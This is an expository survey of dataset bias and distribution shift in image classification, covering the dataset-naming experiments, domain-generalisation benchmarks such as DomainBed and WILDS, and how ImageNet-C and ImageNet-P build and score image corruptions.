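Torralba and Efros suggest four reasons why models trained on one dataset did so poorly on others, even though most of the photographs came from the internet. Selection bias means that a dataset contains more of some kinds of picture than others, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits of putting the object in the middle of the picture and photographing it from similar angles. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handle on the right.

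Label bias arises because categories have vague boundaries and annotators may name the same thing differently, for instance "grass" in one dataset and "lawn" in another. SUN's abbey and church categories could cause the same problem. Unlike the other biases, label bias changes the label recorded for a given image, so P(Y|X) changes and not only P(X). A model can therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset even if it recognises the content of the images equally well.

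Negative-set bias concerns a dataset's negative examples, the pictures that don't show the object. All boats appear on or near water, so a classifier can use water as a spurious cue for boats unless the negative examples include lakes and rivers without boats. To measure this bias, Torralba and Efros tested each detector on the objects of its home dataset but drew the same number of negative examples from all six datasets. For cars in SUN09, average precision fell from 67.6% to 53.8%. Detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost between 15% and 22% of their scores on the two objects. The others lost little or nothing, perhaps because ImageNet's own negative examples were already varied and the task was too easy on Caltech101 and MSRC. Negatives from other datasets can therefore confuse a detector, but Torralba and Efros left open how many negatives would be enough.

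They also worked out an exchange rate between datasets. If n training cars from the dataset used for testing give the same average precision as n/α cars from another dataset, each car from the other dataset is worth α cars from the first. On the PASCAL test, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, and all the exchange rates between different datasets were below one. Average precision also rises only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so they estimated that a modest improvement on PASCAL would need ten times its 1,250 cars, or about 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

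All these figures come from classifiers that were weak by later standards. Torralba and Efros accept that the algorithms may be partly to blame, since people also grow up seeing only a small part of the world and still recognise things elsewhere. But if the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

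### The naming game with web-scale datasets

In the following decade, researchers built much larger collections, partly in the hope of reducing such biases. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three of these collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, CC contains captioned images from around the internet, and DataComp contains captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the correct source 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

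Liu and He tested two uninteresting explanations. The network might have memorised its training images, so they split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. With few enough training images, a network could memorise which set each one belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images. The network might also have relied on traces of file compression or colour processing, so they added noise or blur to all the training and test images, altered their colours, or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy fell no lower than 68.4%, from which they concluded that networks use more than low-level traces.

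Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these distortions miss the most important trace, the original size of the image. The three collections have quite different mixes of image sizes. Researchers resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, and an enlarged small image has different fine detail from a reduced large one. This would also explain why a tiny network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, far above the volunteers.

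They tested the idea in several ways:

- They fed 1,000 computer-generated textures, with no recognisable content, to three networks trained on the naming task. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 49% and 57% to CC.
- They shrank all pictures to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, to weaken the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%.
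- They reduced each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size, and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences reached 88% to 89%, more than on the pictures themselves.

The textures are strong evidence that the networks use image size, since the textures contain nothing else that could identify a source. The subtraction experiment is harder to interpret, because the fine detail lost in resizing lies mostly along edges, so it may still show the outlines of objects. After the double resizing, accuracy was still about twice chance. Image size explains part of the score, but these experiments don't show that it explains all of it.

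Captions provide a check that depends much less on pixels. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had one program describe each picture in words and trained another to guess from the description which dataset the picture came from. The second program was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with longer ones. A caption can't carry traces of resizing, although a blurry picture might lead to a vaguer description. Zeng and colleagues also replaced each picture with a map that showed only which kind of object or surface covered each area, and a network identified the source of these maps with 69.8% accuracy. Even the average colour of a picture gave 48.5%, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker.

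Saleknia and Sabokrou propose another way to measure how datasets differ in content. They use DINOv2 to turn each image into a list of numbers, which they compress to 20. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the images into three groups without using the dataset names. They match the groups to the datasets in the way that gives the most agreement, which was 46.95%, not far above the 33.3% of random guessing. A linear probe on DINOv2's features, trained with the dataset names, reached 66.91%.

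Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that a probe will exploit any trace it can find, and they support this with a test on two versions of the same pictures, the originals and copies sharpened by a super-resolution program. The probe told the versions apart 76.6% of the time, while clustering scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Clustering does seem to ignore resolution, but it finds only the largest divisions among the pictures, such as people against landscapes, and two datasets can differ in content along smaller ones. The match between clusters and datasets stayed weak for every number of groups from two to ten, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Saleknia and Sabokrou also acknowledge that the measure can detect only differences that DINOv2's features represent, and that it may not suit specialised images such as medical scans.

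The three collections therefore probably differ in content less than the 84.7% suggests but more than the 46.95% does. Saleknia and Sabokrou found clear themes among the correctly grouped images, with people and interiors in CC, product pictures and graphics in DataComp, and outdoor views in YFCC.

These scores don't measure how much the differences would reduce a model's performance. The collections have no common set of labels, so Liu and He could not repeat the car experiment. Instead, they trained six networks without labels, each on a different large dataset, and compared their losses (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) on all six datasets. For every test set, the network trained on images from the same dataset had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of the six datasets, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss.

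### Several training domains and one held out

Training on several datasets doesn't always help. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues trained car classifiers on PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Classifiers trained and tested on a single dataset averaged 74.3% precision, compared with 69.9% for one classifier trained on all four.

They then tried to separate what the datasets share from what is peculiar to each. Their method learns one set of weights w for the visual world in general and a correction Δᵢ for each dataset i, so that the classifier for that dataset uses

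wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

Training penalises large corrections, which encourages w to capture what works across all the datasets. For a dataset not used in training, the researchers use w alone. When they trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth, this gave an average gain of 2.8% over a classifier trained on the same three pooled.

Researchers now call this problem domain generalisation. A model trains on data from several domains, each with its own distribution of images and labels, and is tested on a domain it has not seen. In the related problem of domain adaptation, the model can also learn from unlabelled images from the test domain. A benchmark for domain generalisation usually holds out each domain in turn and reports the average accuracy.

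VLCS turns the four datasets of Khosla and colleagues into such a benchmark, with five classes. It is named after PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, which covers seven classes in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and presented it as a harder shift than earlier datasets offered. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet. According to *Vicinity-Guided Discriminative Latent Diffusion for Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation* (2025), DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six domains, compared with 10,729 images in VLCS. DomainNet was built for domain adaptation, but researchers also use it for domain generalisation.

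The held-out domain isn't always out of distribution, because most researchers start from a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs. When they hold out the photographs in PACS and train on the paintings, cartoons and sketches, the network has already learned from other photographs. This helps explain why accuracy on the PACS photographs is usually so high.

### DomainBed and plain training

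By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but researchers had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software package that tests all methods under the same conditions. It includes VLCS, PACS, DomainNet, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in four places), and two sets of handwritten digits.

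The baseline is plain training, or empirical risk minimisation. The researcher pools the images from all the training domains and looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction for image xᵢ is, given its label yᵢ. The rival methods use the information about domains in various ways. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. CORAL makes the features of different domains agree in their means and covariances. DANN trains a second network to name the domain of each image, much as in the naming game, and trains the classifier's features to defeat it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is the best one in every domain.

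Each method has settings, such as the learning rate, that are hard to choose without images from the test domain to try them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compare three rules. Under training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside a fifth of the images from every training domain and picks the settings that do best on them, which assumes that the test domain is similar to the training domains. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, the researcher holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on average on the held-out domains. The oracle rule uses images from the test domain. They don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but include it to see how much a better choice of settings could improve results, and they allow each method only twenty tries.

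The first version of DomainBed compared plain training with eight other methods. The researchers tried twenty random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Rule for choosing settings | Plain training | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
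| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

MMD, like CORAL, makes the features of different domains more alike. For the published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 models. Again no method beat plain training by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Plain training also slightly outperformed the best earlier published results on average, although on PACS it reached 85.5% and the best published result was 87.8%.

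Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their baseline partly to a larger network, ResNet-50, than many earlier researchers had used. They also varied the crops and colours of the training pictures and chose the settings carefully. Much of the apparent progress in earlier papers may therefore have come from weak baselines. The near ties are less surprising given that many of the methods turn into plain training when one of their settings is zero. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out that a special method could help.

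Colored MNIST, one of the digit datasets, shows where a special method might help. Colour is correlated with the label, but the correlation changes between domains, so colour is a spurious cue. This dataset alone accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that plain training loses under leave-one-domain-out validation. With the oracle rule, IRM scored 70.2% on it and plain training 58.5%, but with training-domain validation they scored 51.8% and 52.0%. Some settings made IRM less dependent on colour, but the researchers could find them only by using the test domain.

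### Hospitals, camera traps and waterbirds

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether these were the right datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled ones. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic alternative. Later critics went further and argued that many domain suites are badly specified.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released soon afterwards, collects shifts of this more practical kind. The 2021 version has ten datasets, some of which use text or molecules instead of images. In one, a model is trained to recognise tumour tissue on microscope slides from some hospitals, then tested on slides from another. A second uses photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, with different cameras in the training and test sets, and a third uses satellite images, with the test images taken in later years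 than the training images. The team also measured accuracy without the shift wherever they could, sometimes by training a model on data from the test distribution. Researchers can then distinguish a loss caused by the shift from one caused by a harder test set, which they could not do with Torralba and Efros's percent drop.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 to isolate a single spurious cue, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places. The classifier only has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training pictures.

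Researchers therefore divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the accuracy on the worst group. A classifier that looks only at the background would score zero on waterbirds over land and on landbirds over water. This makes Waterbirds a much more precise test than VLCS or PACS, where many things change at once. However, it covers only one cue, and researchers must know that cue in advance to define the groups. The pasted pictures are also artificial, and a network might respond to the way they were made.

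### Results from 2025 and 2026

DomainBed's procedure is still in use. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) follows it on six datasets, holding out one domain at a time and reserving a fifth of the training data for choosing settings. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares its method's scores on PACS with DomainBed's. The biggest change is that many of the networks are now trained on web-scale data.

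*CoDoL* (2025) gives results for each held-out domain of PACS and VLCS. Its table compares DomainBed's plain training of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that has a similar network.

| Held-out domain | Plain training | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: art | 88.1% | 89.4% | 91.3% |
| PACS: cartoon | 77.9% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| PACS: photo | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
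| PACS: sketch | 79.1% | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| VLCS: Caltech101 | 97.6% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 63.3% | 61.5% | 63.4% |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 72.2% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| VLCS: PASCAL VOC | 76.4% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

Web-scale training added almost 16 points on cartoons and nothing on LabelMe. The web is full of cartoons, so they are hardly out of distribution for CLIP any more. The VLCS domains were all photographs. LabelMe's cluttered scenes may contain several of the five classes, so some of the errors could come from the labels. Caltech101 is still the easiest of the four, as it was in 2011.

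Larger networks have nearly saturated PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier averages 95.0% over the four held-out domains when trained on the frozen features of another version of CLIP, and 95.4% on those of a large DINOv3 network. A method that also uses information about the domain raises the second figure to 96.2%, but its advantage tends to shrink as the networks get larger. It has also become harder to predict which domains will be difficult. With a classifier trained on the other three styles, a medium-sized DINOv3 network scored 97.5% on cartoons but only 79.6% on photographs.

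New methods still report gains over plain training, but these can depend on whether the underlying network is also retrained. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method gains two to four points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home when the underlying network is frozen. When the researchers retrained the whole network and held out the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0% and plain training 95.1%. According to the paper, these photographs resemble ImageNet's, so there is little to gain on them, and most of the method's advantage is in the drawn and painted domains and in VLCS.

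The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Vicinity-Guided Discriminative Latent Diffusion for Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation*, two ways of prompting the same version of CLIP give 76.0% and 80.1% on VLCS. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) added the words "a random style of" to the prompts. This slightly raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP but generally lowered that of two vision transformers, most of all on VLCS, where nearly all the images are ordinary photographs.

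*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the existing suites have too few classes and images to test models such as CLIP properly. This criticism applies more to PACS, which has seven classes, than to DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 reaches only about 46%. Terra Incognita is small but also remains difficult. *SHED* (2026) reports 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP on Office-Home but 33.4% on Terra Incognita, well below the 47.2% that plain training reached there in DomainBed in 2020.

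On Terra Incognita, training on pictures from the other cameras raises accuracy on average, but not at every location. CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's prompts from examples, raises the average to 47.0% but lowers accuracy at one of the four locations from 51.2% to 41.4%. *SHED* reports that CoOp also falls below zero-shot CLIP on PACS and VLCS. Some of what the model learns from the training domains is wrong for the next camera.

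## ImageNet-C and how it is built and scored, 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C, a suite of artificially distorted images, to change one thing about the pictures at a time, whereas cross-dataset tests change many at once.

### People and networks on distorted pictures

Several groups had already tested networks on distorted pictures. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four ImageNet networks, including a version of AlexNet, on 10,000 validation images that they had blurred, compressed, made noisy or reduced in contrast. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. One network recognised a Persian cat in the original photograph but called it a toy poodle after slight blurring. Strong noise (a standard deviation of 90 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) reduced average accuracy to below 20%, although people could still easily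 recognise the pictures. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

The following year, Dodge and Karam (2017) compared people with networks in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to distinguish ten dog breeds. The participants first studied 250 clear photographs, which they could look at again during the test. They saw the most distorted version of each test photograph first, and a clearer one only if they answered wrongly, so they couldn't rely on their memory of the clear picture. The researchers tested the networks the same way. People were more accurate than all three networks on both blurred and noisy photographs, even after the networks had been trained further on the same type of distortion. People's mistakes also had little correlation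 with the networks' mistakes.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger comparison in a laboratory, with twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and chose among 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "chair". Three ordinary ImageNet networks did about as well as people on colour changes but worse on all the other distortions. One network classified almost every very noisy picture as "bottle".

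Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures. These networks easily beat people on the distortion they had trained on, which Dodge and Karam's networks had not done. The two results are compatible because Dodge and Karam had only 250 training photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet, and because Dodge and Karam's participants could look at each picture for as long as they wanted.

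However, the new networks' accuracy did not carry over to distortions they weren't trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight distortions at once but left out one of these two kinds of noise, its accuracy on that noise was still only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it.

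A model may therefore score well on a distorted test set only because it trained on the same distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the 2017 study and an earlier version of the laboratory experiments. They wanted a fixed and varied set of distortions so that researchers could not pick the ones their own method handled well.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has fifteen types of corruption in four groups:

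- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of photographs taken in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete units; and impulse noise, a coloured relative of salt-and-pepper noise.
- **Blur:** defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, motion blur, and zoom blur, which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness, which changes with daylight.
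- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which makes 75 distorted copies of the 50,000-image validation set, or 3.75 million images in total (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019).

The severities run from barely noticeable to nearly destructive, but the same level can reduce accuracy by very different amounts depending on the corruption, and an average over the five levels doesn't show this. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet model at each level. On fog, accuracy falls gradually from 67% at severity 1 to 51% at severity 5. On contrast, it starts at 68% and is still 54% at severity 3, then drops to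 31% at severity 4 and 10% at severity 5.

Researchers also disagree about whether the highest severity level is a reasonable test. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because corruption that strong often hides the object. In its experiments with CLIP, Gaussian noise clearly reduces accuracy only from severity 3, so leaving out severity 5 removes much of the difficulty for a web-trained model. The objection about hidden objects seems too strong, at least for noise. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of about 97 on the 0 to 255 scale, and Dodge and Karam found in preliminary tests that people still did well at 100.

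Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation. They meant these for choosing a model's settings before testing it, but some papers, including *SwordBench*, treat all nineteen corruptions as the benchmark.

### How the program makes noise, fog and compression

The original code is short, and yamle, a software package, contains an adapted version with the parameters for each severity. To add Gaussian noise, the program

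1. scales every colour value to lie between 0 and 1,
2. adds to each value a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, depending on severity, and
3. replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

At severity 5, nearly a fifth of the values in a mid-grey area end up at one of these two limits. This permanently removes information, because many different sums produce the same value.

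For fog, the program first draws a random cloud map with the diamond-square algorithm. It starts from the corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random amount. It then fills in the midpoints of the edges in the same way and repeats the process on smaller and smaller squares. The random amount shrinks from one round to the next, but more slowly at high severities, which makes the fog patchier. The program rescales the finished map so that its values h lie between 0 and 1, and combines it with the picture x:

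x′ = (x + c·h) · m / (m + c)

Here m is the brightest value in the picture, and c sets the amount of fog. If m is 1, severity 1 (c = 1.5) gives x′ = 0.4x + 0.6h, so the picture contributes 40% and the fog 60%. At severity 5 (c = 3), the picture contributes only 25%. Every picture gets its own cloud map.

For JPEG compression, the simplest of the three, the program saves the picture as a JPEG at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7 and opens it again. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and stores each one approximately, so at these settings the edges of the blocks become visible and fine texture disappears.

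Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller versions of the suite for quicker experiments. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. The settings are milder because tiny pictures have less detail to lose. For instance, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise runs only from 0.04 to 0.10. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in an earlier draft of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on pictures of this size do not predict robustness on larger ones.

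### The rule against training on the test corruptions

The 2018 draft forbids training on any of the 75 corruptions. Under the more lenient published version, researchers should avoid doing so and should state clearly whether they did. Both versions allow any other training data, and the published one explicitly allows the usual cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside the 75, such as uniform noise.

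Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how well a model copes with distortions it has not seen before, as people can with a new Instagram filter. If a model were trained on ImageNet-C's fog, that part of the test would be in distribution, and the model's score would overstate its robustness to other distortions. Experiments by Geirhos and colleagues show how large the overstatement can be.

The rule is ambiguous because nobody has defined how different a training distortion must be from the test corruptions. For example, speckle noise, one of the extra corruptions, is closely related to the Gaussian noise in the test. The main dispute about later training methods was whether a gain on ImageNet-C means a gain in general.

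### Average and worst cases

When ImageNet-C appeared, most research on robustness concerned adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered very slightly to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast the two kinds of robustness with a pair of formulas. Corruption robustness is

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where D is the training distribution, f is the classifier, and c is a corruption drawn from a set C according to how often it occurs in the world. The inner part is the classifier's accuracy under one corruption, and E takes the average over corruptions. They write adversarial robustness as

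min_{‖δ‖ₚ < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is a change to the pixel values and b limits its size. The average has become a minimum, so only the most harmful permitted change counts. (Taken literally, the formula applies one δ to all pictures, but an attacker usually computes a new one for each.)

Average accuracy suits uses such as a camera in bad weather, where nobody is trying to fool the model. It is also much easier to measure than worst-case accuracy, since anyone can run a model on a fixed set of files, while finding the worst case requires a search for each model. But a high average does not show that a model can withstand an attacker, and it can hide one corruption on which the model fails badly.

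### Corruption error and its mean

To score a model, the researcher first measures E_{s,c}, its top-1 error on corruption c at severity s. The five errors for each corruption are then added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, which gives the corruption error:

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c}(model) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruptions:

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c

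AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that measures how much worse a model becomes when the pictures are corrupted. They subtract the error on clean pictures, E_clean, from every term:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ [E_{s,c}(model) − E_clean(model)] / Σₛ [E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

Relative mCE is the average of these fifteen values. mCE and relative mCE can move in opposite directions, as in the invented example below. It uses two corruptions, and each error is an average over the five severities.

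| | AlexNet | New model | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 40% | 20% | – | – |
| Fog | 80% | 68% | 68/80 = 85% | 48/40 = 120% |
| Brightness | 50% | 32% | 32/50 = 64% | 12/10 = 120% |
| Mean | – | – | 74.5% | 120% |

The new model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on every kind of picture, so its mCE is 74.5%, compared with 100% for AlexNet. But fog raises its error by 48 points, compared with 40 for AlexNet, and brightness raises it by 12 points, compared with 10. Its relative mCE is therefore 120%, which is worse than AlexNet's 100%.

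These are the published values for the real AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and ResNet-50's is 23.9%.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 104% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 107% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 126% |
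| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 107% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 110% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 97% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 62% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 89% |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 111% |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77% | 132% |

ResNet-50's fifteen corruption errors add up to 1,153, for a mean of 76.9%. The paper reports 76.7%, presumably because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged the values before rounding them.

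ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is its error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the fifteen corruptions, not the share of pictures it gets wrong. On Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's error is 80% of AlexNet's 88.6%, or 70.9%. The same calculation for all fifteen corruptions gives an average error of about 61%, compared with 78.9% for AlexNet.

### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are harder than others. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* explains that this makes the corruptions contribute about equally to the total. In a plain average, impulse noise would contribute far more than brightness because every model makes more mistakes on it.

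The division also gives improvements on different corruptions different weights. One percentage point of error changes the brightness score by 1/56.5 but the impulse noise score by only 1/92.3, so a point on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much. If one of two otherwise identical models lowers its brightness error by 10 points and the other lowers its impulse noise error by 13, the first has the better mCE even though the second has the better plain average.

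The weights are much more unequal in the relative score. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points above its clean level, while impulse noise raises it by almost 49, so a point of error on brightness counts nearly four times as much as one on impulse noise. A single easy corruption can therefore distort the result. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229% on JPEG, which alone raises its relative mCE from about 110% to 118%.

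Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work, including one that is always wrong, which would make mCE the plain average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both mCE and the plain average error. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses "mCE" to mean a plain average over all nineteen corruptions, so its figures aren't comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7%.

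### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks developed for ImageNet over several years, all trained only on clean pictures. VGG-11 and VGG-19 are convolutional networks that are deeper than AlexNet and came between it and the ResNets.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
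| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures, but corruption raised their error by at least as much as it had raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy on uncorrupted pictures. The unequal weights don't explain this result, because without them corruption adds about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and about 37 to ResNet-50's, which is also a ratio of 105%.

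Subtracting errors, however, favours weak models, because they have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet is right on 56.5% of clean pictures and about 21% of corrupted ones, so it keeps 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 39% and keeps 51%, which makes it the more robust of the two by this measure. The published finding is correct about the size of the loss, but the share of accuracy kept has improved.

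The pattern also didn't hold for every design. DenseNet-121, which passes the output of each layer on to many later ones, had a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and a relative mCE of 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a large variant of ResNet, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also called these supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They didn't test people on ImageNet-C, so the comparison depends on the earlier human studies, which used fewer classes and mostly different distortions.

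### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

In the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's prediction stays the same when an image changes very slightly. Each validation image becomes a short video of more than 30 frames. The ten types of sequence are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, and small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. In the shift sequences, the image slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

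The flip probability is the share of steps from one frame to the next at which the model changes its answer. For m sequences of n frames,

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ]

where j runs from 2 to n, xⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and 1[ ] is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A model that changes its answer three times in a 31-frame sequence has a flip probability of 3/30 = 10% on it. The frames with noise don't build on one another, so each one is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten types is the mean flip rate, or mFR.

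ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps in which the image's scale changed slightly, although the changes were not adversarial. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0%. Models that were more accurate under corruption were not always more stable. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate, 66.9% against 72.8%.

The flip rate does not depend on the correct label. A model that gave every image the same label would have a perfect score, so the flip rate is meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure. It also treats a change from one breed of terrier to another the same as a change from a terrier to a lorry.

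### Design choices open to dispute

ImageNet-C's fog formula mixes cloud into the picture without accounting for distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. For frost, the program adds a random piece of a photograph of frost. The code lists six such photographs but draws only from the first five, so these five supply the frost for all 50,000 images at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not compare the results with photographs taken in real bad weather. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), a later suite called ImageNet-3DCC uses the scene's three-dimensional geometry to make its corruptions more realistic.

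The file format affects ImageNet-C scores, probably more than the benchmark's designers expected. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the finished images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption also includes some compression. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares these files with the same corruptions applied in memory. At severity 4 of the contrast corruption, an ordinary model scored 30.7% in memory and 16.2% on the saved files. Compression probably removes much of the faint detail left in a low-contrast picture.

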